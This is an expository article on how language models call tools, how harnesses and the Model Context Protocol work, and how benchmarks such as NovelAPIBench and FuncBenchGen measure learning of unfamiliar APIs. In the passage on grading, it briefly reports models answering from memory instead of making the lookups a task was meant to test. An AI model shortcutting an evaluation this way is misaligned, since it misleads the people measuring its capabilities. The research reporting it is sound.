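# How language models use and learn new tools, and what this does to capability evaluation

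## How a language model uses tools

Tool use lets a language model act on things other than text. On its own, a model only continues the text it is given, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It cannot look up today's exchange rate, open a spreadsheet or run a simulation, but ordinary software can. With tool use, the model's text triggers that software, and the results are fed back to the model as more text. Coding assistants, research assistants and most other products that companies now sell as AI agents work this way.

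A model's weights are the numbers set during training, and they stay fixed while people use the model. Its context is all the text it can read when it produces its next output, including the instructions, the user's question, any documents and what the model has written so far. The length of the context is limited. For GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, the limit was 2,048 tokens, or a few pages.

In-context learning is when a model's context changes what it can do, while its weights stay the same. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) made the term common in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. They typically put between 10 and 100 worked examples of a task into GPT-3's context, then gave it a new case. On one simple task, removing stray symbols from a word, accuracy rose with the number of examples, and it rose more steeply for larger models. They deliberately left open whether a model learns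 a new task from the examples or recognises one it saw in training. The same question applies to tools, since a model that can use an unfamiliar program after reading its manual may be drawing on many similar programs in its training data.

A tool is a program or function outside the model that the model can call and whose output it can read. A schema states a tool's name, its parameters and their types in machine-readable form. A tool call is text the model writes that the surrounding software runs as a command. This software is the harness, which many papers call a scaffold. It also supplies the prompts, manages the context and determines when to stop. An agent is a model together with its harness and tools, acting over many steps. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model paired with a harness, and divides the harness into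 six parts, which handle observation, context, control, action, stored state and verification.

### One exchange from start to finish

Suppose a developer gives a model a single invented tool, a unit converter. In simplified form its schema might look like this, in JSON, a common plain-text notation for structured data:

```json
{
  "name": "convert_units",
  "description": "Converts a quantity from one unit to another.",
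  "parameters": {
    "value": "number",
    "from_unit": "string",
    "to_unit": "string"
  }
}
```

A user asks how many litres the 12-gallon fuel tank of an old British car holds. The harness places the schema in the context along with the question. The model receives the schema as ordinary text in a familiar format. According to OpenAI's *Function calling*, the company's interface inserts such definitions into the standing instructions, in a syntax on which OpenAI has trained its models. The definitions take up room in the context, and the developer pays for them as input.

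The model then produces a call where an answer would otherwise stand:

```json
{"name": "convert_units",
 "arguments": {"value": 12, "from_unit": "gallon", "to_unit": "litre"}}
```

So far the model has only written text. The harness detects the call, extracts the arguments and runs the converter. Suppose the converter rejects the request and returns the error `unknown unit "gallon": use gal_us or gal_imp`. The harness appends the error to the context and runs the model again on the question, the schema, the failed call and the error. The model writes a second call with `gal_imp`, the harness runs it, and the converter returns `54.55`. On its third run, the model writes an ordinary sentence giving the capacity as about 54.6 litres. This output contains no call, so the harness stops and passes the sentence to the user.

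OpenAI divides tool calling into five steps: the developer's application sends the model a request that includes the tools, the model returns a tool call, the application executes it, the application sends a second request with the tool's output, and the model gives a final response or makes further calls. Because the application always executes the calls, it can refuse one or ask a person to approve it first.

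The model's weights did not change between the failed call and the successful one. The model corrected the call using one line of error text in its context, which is about the smallest case there is of learning a tool in context. The correction is lost when the context ends, so the model may try "gallon" again in the next user's conversation unless the developer improves the schema, for instance by replacing the free string with a list of permitted unit codes. Forcing every call to fit the existing schema would not have prevented the error, because "gallon" is a valid string.

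### Calls written as data and calls written as code

The converter call above is structured data, consisting of a tool's name and a set of arguments. The model can instead write a short program that calls the tools as functions. The choice makes little difference for one conversion but matters a good deal when a task needs dozens of calls.

Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* gives the example of finding which members of a 20-person team exceeded their travel budget last quarter. One tool lists the team, another fetches a person's expenses, and a third gives the budget for each staff level. With structured calls, the model requests 20 expense reports of 50 to 100 lines each, all of which enter the context, and has to add up the expenses in text. With code, the model writes a Python script that loops over the team, totals the expenses and compares them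 with the budgets. The script pauses whenever it needs a tool's result, and only the names of the two or three people over budget enter the context. On a set of complex research tasks, Anthropic found that this approach reduced average token use from 43,588 to 27,297. Anthropic was testing its own feature, but some saving is unsurprising because the intermediate results stay out of the context.

The drawback of a script is that it fixes in advance what happens to each result. OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling* recommends direct calls when each result should affect the model's next decision or when an action needs someone's approval. A script that used `gal_us` to convert 500 British tank sizes would get them all wrong without producing an error message.

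The use of code as the action format goes back at least to *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (2024), whose agents wrote every action in Python. Patel, Sen and colleagues ran a broader test in *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (August 2026), giving 14 models 309 problems from BFCL v4, a function-calling benchmark, once with structured calls and once with code. Eleven models did at least as well with code, and GPT-5.6-Sol rose from 72.2% with structured calls to 82.8% with code. But GPT-4o fell from 81.9% to 55.0%, and GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4-mini fell by similar amounts, because all three tended to write the two characters that stand for a line break where the script needed a real one, which made the script invalid Python. Because of these losses, the average over all 14 models was slightly higher with structured calls (78.6%) than with code (77.0%). Model generation, which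 Patel and colleagues give as the reason for the split, cannot fully explain it, since GPT-5.4-mini dates from March 2026 and the smaller GPT-5-nano, seven months older, did not make the mistake.

When a task required many independent structured calls at once, Claude Sonnet 5 issued the complete set every time up to 70 calls, 75% of the time at 72, and never at 100. It had no trouble with 100 calls when it wrote them as code. GPT-5.6-Sol also managed 100 structured calls, so the limit is specific to certain models, not inherent to structured calls. All of these results measure only how well models write calls. The functions in this test just returned the arguments they received, so a model that needed a circle's circumference for its next call had to calculate it itself.

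### From WebGPT to a shared protocol

Researchers at first had to train models to use each tool. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) gave GPT-3 a text-only web browser with commands for searching, clicking and scrolling. A model trained on ordinary text could not use the browser because it did not know the format of a valid command, so they collected about 6,000 human demonstrations and trained the model on those. Less than a year later, in *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) got a model to use tools without further training by putting one to six worked examples in its context. Their agent alternated between writing out its reasoning, taking an action such as a Wikipedia lookup, and reading the text that came back. Learning this pattern from examples alone depended on scale. The 540-billion-parameter version of Google's PaLM could do it, but on multi-step questions the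 two smaller versions did worse with ReAct than with any of three simpler prompting methods. After training on 3,000 examples, they did better with ReAct than with the other three.

In *Toolformer*, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) went back to training but generated the examples automatically. Their model inserted possible calls to a calculator, a search engine and three other tools into ordinary text, and software ran them. The researchers then measured the model's error in predicting the words that followed each call under three conditions: with no call, with the call but no result, and with both the call and its result. They kept a call only if the error with both was lower than each of the other two by at least a set threshold. After training on the calls they kept, a model with 6.7 billion parameters beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion, on three tests of factual completion.

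Each of these projects connected its tools to its model by hand. In November 2024 Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets developers make that connection once. A program that offers tools, known as a server, lists them on request with descriptions and schemas. Any compatible harness can give that list to its model and send the model's calls to the server as standard messages. OpenAI adopted the protocol in March 2025, and that December Anthropic gave it to a fund under the Linux Foundation. The current specification, dated 28 July 2026, removes hidden session memory. A server that must keep information between calls can instead return an identifier, which the model copies into its next call.

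In its own announcement, the Model Context Protocol project (2026) reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main development kits. Automated builds probably account for many of these. The directory described in Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) is a better indication of variety, and it held more than 950 servers. One server can offer dozens of tools; Anthropic counted 35 in GitHub's. As of 2026, OpenAI offers developers built-in web and file search, function calling, tool calls from code, a search function for finding tools, and connections to remote MCP servers, and Anthropic has close equivalents.

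### Three kinds of knowledge

A task that needs a tool may require three kinds of knowledge: that the tool exists, how to call it, and what its output means in the tool's field. A model can have any one of these without the other two.

Making a model aware that a tool exists is trivial with one converter but difficult with hundreds of tools. Anthropic found that the definitions of 58 tools from five servers took up about 55,000 tokens before anyone had asked a question. OpenAI's guide suggests keeping fewer than 20 functions available at the start of a turn. Both companies now let the harness hold back most definitions and give the model a search tool. OpenAI's *Tool search* describes how this loads matching definitions into the context as the model needs them. In Anthropic's internal tests on large tool collections, tool search raised Claude Opus 4's score from 49% to 74% and Opus 4.5's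 from 79.5% to 88.1%. The search matches names and descriptions, so it may miss a useful tool whose description is vague. An agent with a command line can also run programs that no schema mentions, provided the model knows of them from training or finds them on the machine.

A model needs more than a tool's schema to call the tool correctly. In an example from Anthropic, a function for filing support tickets takes a due date of type "string". Both "2024-11-06" and "Nov 6, 2024" are strings, but the server may accept only one of them. The schema also doesn't show whether a user's identifier is a bare number or needs a prefix. In Anthropic's own tests, adding a few sample calls to the tool definitions raised accuracy on complicated parameters from 72% to 90%.

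The model must also work out what the output means. If the model in the example had chosen `gal_us`, the converter would have returned 45.42, which is a correct conversion but the wrong answer for a British car. Nothing in the schema or the output would have revealed the mistake. Such cases are common in professional software. A structural analysis program may report that a beam sags by 31 millimetres, but whether that is acceptable depends on the span, the use of the building and the local code, none of which need appear in the output. Developers can attach a schema to a tool's results as well, but it lists fields and types, which help a script to parse a number and do little to show what it means. Better documentation of the interface should prevent malformed calls but may do nothing for misread results, and a benchmark's final score does not distinguish between the two failures.

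### How benchmarks score agents

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines the usual terms. A task is a single test with defined inputs and success criteria, a trial is one attempt at it, and a grader is the logic that scores the attempt. The evaluation harness is the software that runs the trials and adds up the scores, and it is separate from the agent's harness. Any score measures the model and the agent's harness together, so the same model can score differently in a different agent harness.

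The simplest graders compare the model's tool calls with a reference list, as in the test by Patel and colleagues. Coding benchmarks usually run tests that the agent has not seen. SWE-bench Verified uses real problem reports from Python projects, and a solution passes only if the tests that used to fail now succeed and no others break. When the task is to change something, the grader inspects the final state. If an agent says it has booked a flight, the grader checks the database for the reservation. For open-ended work such as research reports, graders are often other models applying a written rubric, or people.

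All of these grading methods can go wrong. Comparing a model's calls with a reference list penalises valid solutions that the list's designers did not foresee, and checking only the final answer can reward a model that never used the tool. Patel and colleagues saw models name the three most populous countries on a list from memory, skipping the lookups that the task was meant to test. Tasks can also contain faults. An audit of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, found tests that expect a script at a particular file path that the instructions never mention. Anthropic advises that when a leading model fails a task in all of 100 trials, a broken task is a more likely explanation than an incapable model. This rule is less reliable with an unfamiliar tool, because the model may really be unable to use it. A reference solution that passes the grader at least shows that the task can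 be done.

Results also depend on how many attempts count. The measure written pass@k is the chance that at least one of k trials succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p on each independent trial, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k  and  pass^k = p^k.

With p = 0.75 and three trials, pass@3 is about 98% and pass^3 about 42%. Pass@3 is the better measure when someone can check several candidates and keep a good one, and pass^3 is better for a service that has to be right every time. Neither can be calculated from a benchmark's average alone, because an average of 75% could come from an agent with a 75% chance on every task or from one that always solves three quarters of the tasks and never solves the rest. For the second agent, both measures stay at 75% regardless of the number of trials. Telling the two agents apart requires repeated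 runs of the same tasks.

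## What makes a tool unfamiliar to a model

A tool is unfamiliar to a model if the model cannot use it correctly without new information about it. Unfamiliarity therefore depends on the model. A library released in spring may be unfamiliar to a model whose training data ends the winter before, but routine for that model's successor. Unfamiliarity is also a matter of degree. In the fuel-tank example, once the model had the unit converter's schema, it only had to learn that the converter required `gal_imp` instead of "gallon".

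Unfamiliarity is different from difficulty. Sorting a list of numbers takes one line of Python. In Brainfuck, a minimal language with eight one-character commands, it is tedious even for a person who has memorized them, because the language has no named variables or functions. A model that can sort in Python but not in Brainfuck may lack information about Brainfuck, or it may have the information and find the notation hard to work in. An open problem in mathematics is difficult even in a proof language the model knows well. To separate unfamiliarity from difficulty, evaluators can supply the missing information and test again. If the score then matches what the model achieves with a familiar tool, the problem was unfamiliarity. Any remaining gap is harder to interpret, because the notation may be awkward or the model may have learned poorly from the information supplied.

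### How researchers establish unfamiliarity

Many tests use release dates to identify unfamiliar tools, since a model cannot have seen a tool that came out after its training data ends. But developers do not always publish the training cutoff date, and later rounds of training may add newer material. A new function may also resemble an old one in another library closely enough that the model can guess how to call it.

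Another approach is to count public code. EsoLang-Bench, which tests models on obscure programming languages, counts public repositories. These counts are a proxy for training data, which outsiders cannot inspect. They miss private code and any practice problems a developer generates for its own model. They also miss documentation, since a language with very few repositories may still have a complete manual online.

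Researchers can also test the model directly. *NovelAPIBench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) keeps a task that uses recent functions only if the model fails it three times without documentation. Three failures are fairly weak evidence that the functions are unfamiliar. A model that solves a task with probability p on each attempt will fail all three attempts with probability (1 − p)^3, which is 34% when p = 0.3. On a retest, the model would solve some of the remaining tasks without documentation, because the filter had selected its unlucky runs. Repeated failure can also mean that the task is hard or faulty.

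Researchers scramble a tool's names so that models can't rely on memory of the tool. *ScrambleToolBench* (2026), for instance, tests models on scrambled commands, with unscrambled ones as a control. But scrambling also removes descriptive names such as `sort_list`, which help even a model that has never seen the tool. *ALIAS* (2026) measures this effect in TLA+, a formal language for specifying computer systems. On tasks that a Qwen model had never seen, renaming still lowered correctness by 4.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 8.4). Grading can also inflate the loss. Renaming cut Claude Opus 4.8's correctness by about a third, but the loss came from 78 tasks where the grader required random names that weren't given in the task. On the 33 tasks that included every name, the loss was 7.3 points, with a confidence interval that included zero.

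The strictest method of making a tool unfamiliar is to generate functions during the test, so that nobody can have published them beforehand. Even then, only the contents of the functions are new, and their form will be familiar to a model that has been trained on thousands of function schemas.

### Names, signatures and call formats

Renaming a known function can make it unfamiliar to some models, even though the schema supplies the new name. AgentLM-7B, a small model fine-tuned on records of agents at work, shops in a simulated online store through two actions, search and click. When Tajdini, Kaur and Qi (2026), in *One Task, Many Interfaces*, renamed these to find and press, the model's reward fell from 78.9 to 5.5. They attribute the drop to a shortcut. If the training interface never changes, recognising a familiar name earns the same reward as reading the tool's description, so nothing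 in training favours reading. After they trained the model to act consistently under neutral identifiers such as `function_01`, it scored 76.0 with find and press, but its score still fell to zero when they swapped the names so that each suggested the other action.

Most models are much less brittle than this. In *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents*, Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026) rewrote the tools of a simulated environment into 31 equivalent schemas that software could translate back into the original actions. They ran the same 2,748 tasks on nine open-weight models using all 32 versions, including the original, and on two closed models using 13 of them. Among the open-weight models, meaningless function names hurt only the smallest. Putting a class name in front of each function name made little difference to the open-weight models, but it was one of the changes that the closed models,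 GPT-6 Luna and GLM-5.3-Flash, handled poorly. So whether a renamed function counts as unfamiliar depends on the model, as the definition implies.

When a function's signature has changed, the one the model learned is wrong. For example, the Python library scikit-learn renamed the `sparse` argument of its `OneHotEncoder` to `sparse_output`. A model that learned the old version will use the old name, so documentation has to correct what the model learned as well as supply the new name. Such a function is unfamiliar under the definition, although the model may be able to describe accurately what it does. If the old call fails, the error message exposes the mistake, but if the call still runs and now means something different, the model gets no warning.

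A known operation in an unusual call format is the hardest case to classify, because the model may fail from unfamiliarity or from difficulty. Qwen3-4B solved 77% of Liu, Tan and colleagues' tasks under the original schema. Its success fell to 7% when it had to request a tool's argument names before each use, but one sentence explaining the convention raised it to 52%, so the problem was mostly unfamiliarity. In another version, the model had to open a transaction, enter the arguments one call at a time and then commit. It solved 28% of the tasks, and only 34% with a sentence of explanation. This looks more like difficulty, because the model still could not follow the rule reliably after being told it. Reinforcement learning on a mixture of schemas that included this one raised success to 62%, so a model may need practice to learn some things that a manual can't state.

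### Newer Claude models and other programs' edit tools

In *Better Models*, a July 2026 post, the programmer Armin Ronacher reported that Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes misused the file-editing tool of Pi, a coding harness, while older Claude models did not. The tool takes a file path and a list of edits, each with two fields, `oldText` and `newText`. The newer models added extra fields, such as `requireUnique`, `matchCase` or `oldText2`, and Pi rejected the calls. In the rejected calls Ronacher inspected, the old and new text were correct to the byte.

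The failure depended heavily on context. Fresh requests to edit a file never produced it, and Ronacher needed another user's recorded sessions to reproduce it. When he continued that user's session, Opus 4.8 failed about 20% of the time. Removing the model's earlier reasoning from the history halved the rate. Strict mode, which apparently stops the model from writing fields the schema does not permit, eliminated the failure in his runs.

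Ronacher thinks this happens because Anthropic now trains its models in Claude Code, its own coding harness, or in something very similar. Claude Code's edit tool has a flat schema with a file path, an old string, a new string and an optional flag, `replace_all`. Ronacher found in the program's minified code that it accepts alternative field names and silently drops unknown ones. A model trained in such a harness would still be rewarded when it invented a field. It might also learn that an edit can include one optional extra field. Pi's schema doesn't define one, so the model would make up a name each time, which would explain the dozens of different names.

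Other evidence supports part of this. Anthropic's *How tool use works* recommends the company's published tool schemas, saying that they are "trained-in" and that Claude calls them more reliably than custom tools that do the same thing. *Continually improving our agent harness*, by Heule and Katz of the coding-agent company Cursor, reports that OpenAI trains its models to edit files with patches, while Anthropic trains its models to use string replacement. It says that giving a model the other format uses more reasoning tokens and causes more mistakes, but it gives no figures. Simon Willison (2026), in a post linking to Ronacher's, asked whether harnesses should therefore include several edit tools, as Cursor's already does. Mavrin's *In harmony with gpt-oss* (2026) found that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had called `apply_patch` 860 times in published benchmark logs, although the harness offered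 no such tool. The errors stopped once he added it.

A trained-in preference for certain tools is thus well supported. The claim that it has grown from one Claude generation to the next rests on Ronacher's post, which gives no trial counts and no failure rates for the older models. His 20% figure comes from one user's session. Other causes are also possible. For example, newer models may write more reasoning before an edit, and that reasoning clearly contributed to the failures.

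A controlled test would take many recorded sessions, stop each one just before an edit, and have older and newer Claude models continue it with strict mode off. Each model would use Claude Code's flat schema, Pi's nested schema, and a nested schema with Claude Code's field names, to separate the effects of nesting and naming. The experimenters would count invalid fields in the raw output, before any harness repaired them. If Ronacher is right, newer models should do worse than older ones on Pi's schema and no worse on Claude Code's. Distinguishing a 20% failure rate from a 10% one takes about 200 independent trials per condition, and more if many trials continue the same session.

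Even a clear result would not establish the cause, since only Anthropic can vary Claude's training, but researchers can vary the training of open models. Liu, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on demonstrations that used only the original schema, and its success rate fell from 66% to 40% under a version that grouped the tools by class. Reinforcement learning on the original schema alone did not lower its success rate under any version. *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026) reports a similar contrast, in which fine-tuning tied agents more and more closely to particular tool symbols, while reinforcement learning preserved accuracy better. These results count somewhat against Ronacher's view that reinforcement learning is to blame. But Liu, Tan and colleagues used an environment that rejected invalid calls, and found that training repaired weak schemas only under that condition,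 whereas Ronacher's explanation depends on a harness that accepts invalid calls.

### Fitting the interface to the model

If models prefer certain names, a developer can rename the tools to suit them. Lee, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools*, automated this. They gave a model the description of a tool, had it propose 32 names, and scored each name s_i by how many of the others were spelled similarly:

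φ(s_i) = the number of names s_j (j ≠ i) with d(s_i, s_j) ≤ 0.2 × L

Here d is the number of single-character changes that turn one name into the other, and L is the length of the longest candidate. The name with the highest score replaces the original. The method is based on tests for memorised data and on the idea that a model's answers cluster around material it has often seen.

Lee and colleagues tested four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. On MetaTool, a benchmark with 199 tools, Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy in recognising that no available tool fitted the request rose from 43.6% to 60.6%. On RoTBench, which has 568 tools but only 105 test cases, Llama-3.1-8B chose the right tool 68.6% of the time, up from 58.1%. The same model's calls to plausible but nonexistent tools on MetaTool fell by 80%. Llama-3.1-8B's success rate on complete tasks improved less, from 9.7% to 11.1% on the retail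 part of τ-Bench. Larger models also gained less on average.

One control suggests that familiarity explains only part of the improvement. Two annotators with software backgrounds renamed the MetaTool tools by hand to make them more intuitive. Llama-3.1-8B did nearly as well with these names as with the automatic ones, within 2.5 points on all four subtasks, and Qwen2.5-3B did better with the annotators' names on two. Many of the original names were obscure. For example, the automatic method changed `Figlet`, a program that turns text into lettering made of characters, to `ascii_converter`. In blind comparisons, people preferred the automatic names about half the time and the originals about a tenth of the time. Much of the improvement probably came from clearer names, which would help any person or model new to the tools.

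Johnson, Pain and West (2025), in *Natural Language Tools*, changed the call format but not the tools. In their system, a model writes brief reasoning and lists every tool with YES or NO beside it, then a parser runs the chosen tools. Across ten models and 6,400 trials, models selected tools with 87.5% accuracy, compared with 69.1% using structured calls. Open-weight models improved more (from 58.7% to 84.8%) than closed models (from 79.6% to 90.2%). Johnson and colleagues suggest that companies with closed models invest more in training for structured calls, which would mean that familiarity with the format explains the difference.

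Their design cannot establish that, because several things changed along with the format. In the plain-language version, the model also chose tools in a separate step, was told to reason first, and had to make a decision about every tool. Any of these changes might help with structured calls as well. The test was also narrow, with only 32 distinct single-turn user messages. Its tools took no parameters, so it did not cover the part of a call where Ronacher saw Claude go wrong.

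### Functions that no model has seen

Maekawa, Hassell and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Benchmarking*, avoided having to know what a model has seen by inventing functions during the test. Their generator, FuncBenchGen, builds a hidden network in which one function's output serves as another's input. The researchers set the number of functions the solution requires, the length of the longest chain of dependencies (the depth), and the number of irrelevant functions. The generator first builds a chain of the required depth, then attaches the remaining required functions to supply further inputs. Irrelevant functions may accept values from this network or be unconnected to it. Each function gets a random name, such as `func_yep`, and each variable gets a type and a random three-digit value.

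The model receives the functions' schemas, some starting values and a target variable, and has to work out the order of calls by matching types. If the function that produces the target needs two values and the model has found only one, filling in some other number for the second makes the function return a random wrong value with no error message. Under this setup, the model cannot recall the answer and has almost no chance of guessing it.

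GPT-5 did best of the seven models tested, solving 72.5% of tasks that required five functions, 38.2% with ten and 15.0% with twenty. GPT-4.1 solved 12.0%, 2.2% and 0.2%. If GPT-5 were equally likely to get each call right however many a task required, its result on five functions would imply about 53% on ten and 28% on twenty, so the number of calls alone does not explain the decline. Larger networks were also deeper on average, and GPT-5 did worse on deeper ones. With ten required functions, it solved nearly 90% of tasks at depth 1 and less than 30% at depths 4 to 8. Irrelevant functions lowered scores most when they connected to the solution. GPT-5 scored slightly higher with unconnected ones than without them.

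Hardly any errors involved a nonexistent function or the wrong number of inputs. In 79.6% of its faulty calls, GPT-5 used a value it had not yet obtained, and in the rest it used a wrong value. Maekawa and colleagues then had every function repeat all the values found so far, which gave the model no new information. GPT-5's success rate on five-function tasks rose from 62.5% to 81.3%, but Qwen3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash improved little or got slightly worse.

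These functions were completely new to the models, yet the models could nearly always form a valid call from the schema alone. They failed at keeping track of values and ordering the calls, because the task was difficult rather than because the tools were unfamiliar. The experiments varied the network but always used random names, so they don't measure how much the names themselves reduced performance. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, so its scores here are a poor guide to how well current models track values and order calls.

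## Learning a tool from documentation, examples and written procedures

A model needed little more than a schema to call the invented functions in FuncBenchGen, because each one just turned typed values into another value. Functions in real software usually need more explanation. For example, diffusers, a Python library for generating images, video and sound, has a recent function called `kaiser_sinc_filter1d`. It creates a low-pass filter, a short list of numbers that a program can use to remove high frequencies from a recording.

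Written material can describe this function in several ways. At a minimum, it must give the function's full name, which a program needs to call it. The signature lists three parameters, `cutoff`, `half_width` and `kernel_size`, and includes notes, for example that the cutoff is a fraction of the sampling rate between 0 and 0.5. A usage example shows a call with plausible values, then how to reshape the result and apply it to a signal. A description of behaviour explains the design in prose, and the 21 lines of source code show exactly what the function computes. A written procedure covers a whole job instead of one function. For instance, the procedure for reducing the sampling rate of a set of recordings would be to filter each recording and then keep every fourth sample, because the reverse order distorts the sound.

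*Tool Documentation Enables Zero-Shot Tool-Usage with Large Language Models* (Hsieh et al., 2023) was an early comparison of documentation with demonstrations, which are complete solved tasks placed in the context. It reported that documentation alone worked about as well as demonstrations on existing benchmarks, and clearly better on a new set of tasks with hundreds of tools. A few demonstrations cannot cover that many tools, whereas documentation has an entry for each. The result does not show which parts of an entry matter.

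### Which parts of the documentation matter

Liu and colleagues built *NovelAPIBench* to answer that. The benchmark covers APIs, meaning the functions, classes and methods that a library offers to other programs. The figures below come from the paper's revised version, which cites work from July 2026; the first version dates from June.

To find APIs that might be new to a model, their software installed and compared two releases of each of 21 Python libraries, the last one before December 2023 and the latest one. It found 2,600 candidates that were either new or had a changed signature. For each one, GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, helped assemble the documentation and wrote up to three tasks of increasing difficulty. Each task describes what a piece of code should do without naming the API, and the model under test fills in the missing lines.

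The researchers filtered the tasks separately for each model. They kept a task only if the model failed it three times without documentation and GPT-5-mini solved it at least once in three attempts with all the documentation. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a 2024 coding model with 7 billion parameters, this left 1,670 tasks on 856 APIs. The GPT-5-mini requirement removed more than a fifth of the tasks that Qwen had failed. Some of those were presumably faulty, but others may just have been hard, so scores with full documentation are probably higher than they would be on an unfiltered set.

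The test software grades an answer by running it and recording its calls to the target API. It compares the returned values with those from a reference solution, or compares the arguments if the values are uninformative. For about 13% of tasks neither comparison works, and the software only checks that the call took place. It never checks the program's final output, and a model that writes its own correct version of the function fails. The benchmark therefore measures only whether a model can use a particular API.

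Qwen2.5-Coder-7B solved these shares of the tasks, with one attempt at each:

| Documentation supplied | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 0.8% |
| Description of behaviour | 3.2% |
| Name | 20.4% |
| Name and signature | 43.0% |
| Name, signature and description | 46.9% |
| Source code | 50.0% |
| Name, signature and source code | 58.1% |
| Usage examples | 67.2% |
| Name, signature and usage examples | 69.5% |
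| Everything | 71.4% |

The 3.2% for descriptions is low partly because the model received the prose without the separate field that gives the API's name. Only 14% of its answers in that condition contained a call to the API. A fairer comparison is how much each kind of material helped when added to the name and signature. Descriptions added 3.9 percentage points, source code 15.1 and examples 26.5.

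Examples and source code both reveal the name and parameters, so examples probably work better because they help the model fit the call into the surrounding program. Among answers that called the right API, 76% passed when the model had examples and 59% when it had the name and signature.

One flaw in the design favoured examples. GPT-5-mini was given the usage examples when it wrote the tasks, so the tasks may resemble them. Liu and colleagues checked this by generating new examples that were not used to write or filter the tasks. On the 1,617 tasks they could compare, the success rate with examples alone fell from 67.8% to 61.0%, and the lead over signatures shrank from 23.4 points to 16.5. Resemblance may account for nearly a third of the original advantage. The new examples still beat source code by 10.6 points.

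Given complete documentation, Qwen solved 86.0% of the easy tasks, which typically needed three lines of code, but only 44.4% of the hard ones, which typically needed fifteen. Much of the remaining failure is probably due to the difficulty of the tasks rather than unfamiliarity with the tool.

### Signatures matter more when an API has changed

Adding an API's name and signature to the examples helped more with changed APIs than with new ones in all six models that Liu and colleagues tested. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, it raised success from 61.2% to 71.4% on APIs whose signature had changed since the older release, but only from 68.5% to 69.1% on new APIs.

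The reason is clear from one of the changed functions, which computes position codes for image patches in diffusers. It used to take two arguments and return an array for the numerical library NumPy. It now has a third argument, `output_type`, which a caller must set to get a tensor for the machine-learning library PyTorch. An example that relies on the default looks just like a call to the old version, so it gives the model no sign of the new option, which the signature does list.

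A model also needs less help with a changed API than with a new one because it already knows what the API is for. With the name and signature alone, Qwen solved 58.8% of tasks on changed APIs and 39.6% on new ones. When the researchers substituted the fresh examples, signatures alone beat examples alone by 8.0 points on changed APIs. So the finding that examples are the most useful single component applies to new APIs. When a library's interface has changed, it helps to give the model the new signature, and it helps more to also point out what changed.

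Some of these APIs may not have been new to every model, since the December 2023 boundary is earlier than the models' release dates. Liu and colleagues repeated the analysis with only the APIs that appeared after each model's release, or after its training cutoff if the developer had published one. Examples still outperformed signatures in all six models. The extra benefit of signatures for changed APIs remained positive in all six but was statistically significant in only four.

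### Documentation that a search has to find

In the tests so far, the model received only the documentation of the right API. In practice, software often has to find that documentation. Liu and colleagues replaced the hand-picked documentation with the five best matches from a search over all the APIs in the same field. The search used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. With full documentation supplied for each API, success fell from 71.4% to 51.0%.

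The search missed the target API in 23% of the tasks, and the model almost always failed those tasks. Success also fell, from 74.7% to 65.3%, on tasks where the search found the target. Weighted by the number of tasks in each group, these rates imply that about a third of the total loss occurred on tasks where the search found the target.

There are two likely reasons. The researchers had cut the documentation into pieces of up to 512 words and counted a search as successful if it returned any piece about the target, so the model might have received the source code without the examples. The other results could also mislead the model, because they described APIs from the same field. The experiment does not separate these effects, but misleading results probably cause some of the harm. A name and signature usually fit into one piece, and success with those still fell by about 4 points when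 the search found the target. The tool-search features that OpenAI and Anthropic offer could have the same weakness, particularly as tool collections grow and contain more similar tools.

All six models were small open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. On the 1,476 tasks shared by the three Qwen2.5-Coder models, the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models each solved about 85% with full documentation, compared with 72% for the smallest. Examples beat signatures by 18 to 25 points in all six models, which suggests that this ranking is fairly stable, but all six are far less capable than the leading models of 2026.

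Training might narrow the differences. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on tasks for 80% of the APIs and tested it on 348 tasks for the others. With full documentation, success rose from 71.3% to 82.8%. A second model, trained on material that usually mixed the right documentation with that of two other APIs, reached 85.3%. Without documentation, neither trained model solved more than 2.3% of the tasks, so they had learned to use documentation but still needed it for APIs they had not seen. Some of the gain reflects the grading rule, because the model wrote its own version of the function in 6.9% of the tasks before training and in only 0.3% afterwards. Still, a company that trains its models heavily on tool use may well benefit more from the same documentation than these figures suggest.

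### Web services with and without their documentation

Each task in *NovelAPIBench* requires a few lines of code around one API. *Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) tested agents on longer tasks in working replicas of four commercial services: Slack for messaging, Box for file storage, Linear for project tracking, and Google Calendar. The agents wrote commands that sent web requests to these replicas. After each run, the grader compared the replica's database with a copy from before the run. It gave no credit if the agent had changed anything the task did not call for, such as deleting an unrelated file.

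Nine models attempted 224 tasks under three conditions. In the first, the prompt gave only the name of the service and its web address. In the second, it also contained the documentation for that service, which took 3,200 to 10,000 tokens. In the third, it contained the documentation for all four services, about 22,300 tokens.

Without documentation, DeepSeek-V3.2 completed 76% of the tasks. This suggests that the model already knew much about the services from training, although agents could also explore a service by sending it requests. Adding the relevant documentation raised the completion rate by 7.0 points on average. A second measure, which gives partial credit and more weight to tasks with many requirements, rose by only 2.4 points, and that increase might be due to chance. Pysklo and colleagues conclude that documentation helps agents more with simpler tasks than with complex ones.

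Hubs, a Box feature for collecting content to share, happened to allow a better test of learning because Box introduced it in July 2025, after the training data of most of these models had ended. Documentation raised the partial-credit score by 19.0 points on the 13 tasks that involved Hubs and by 3.4 points on the other 35 Box tasks. DeepSeek-V3.2 gained 31.9 points on the Hubs tasks and lost a point on the others.

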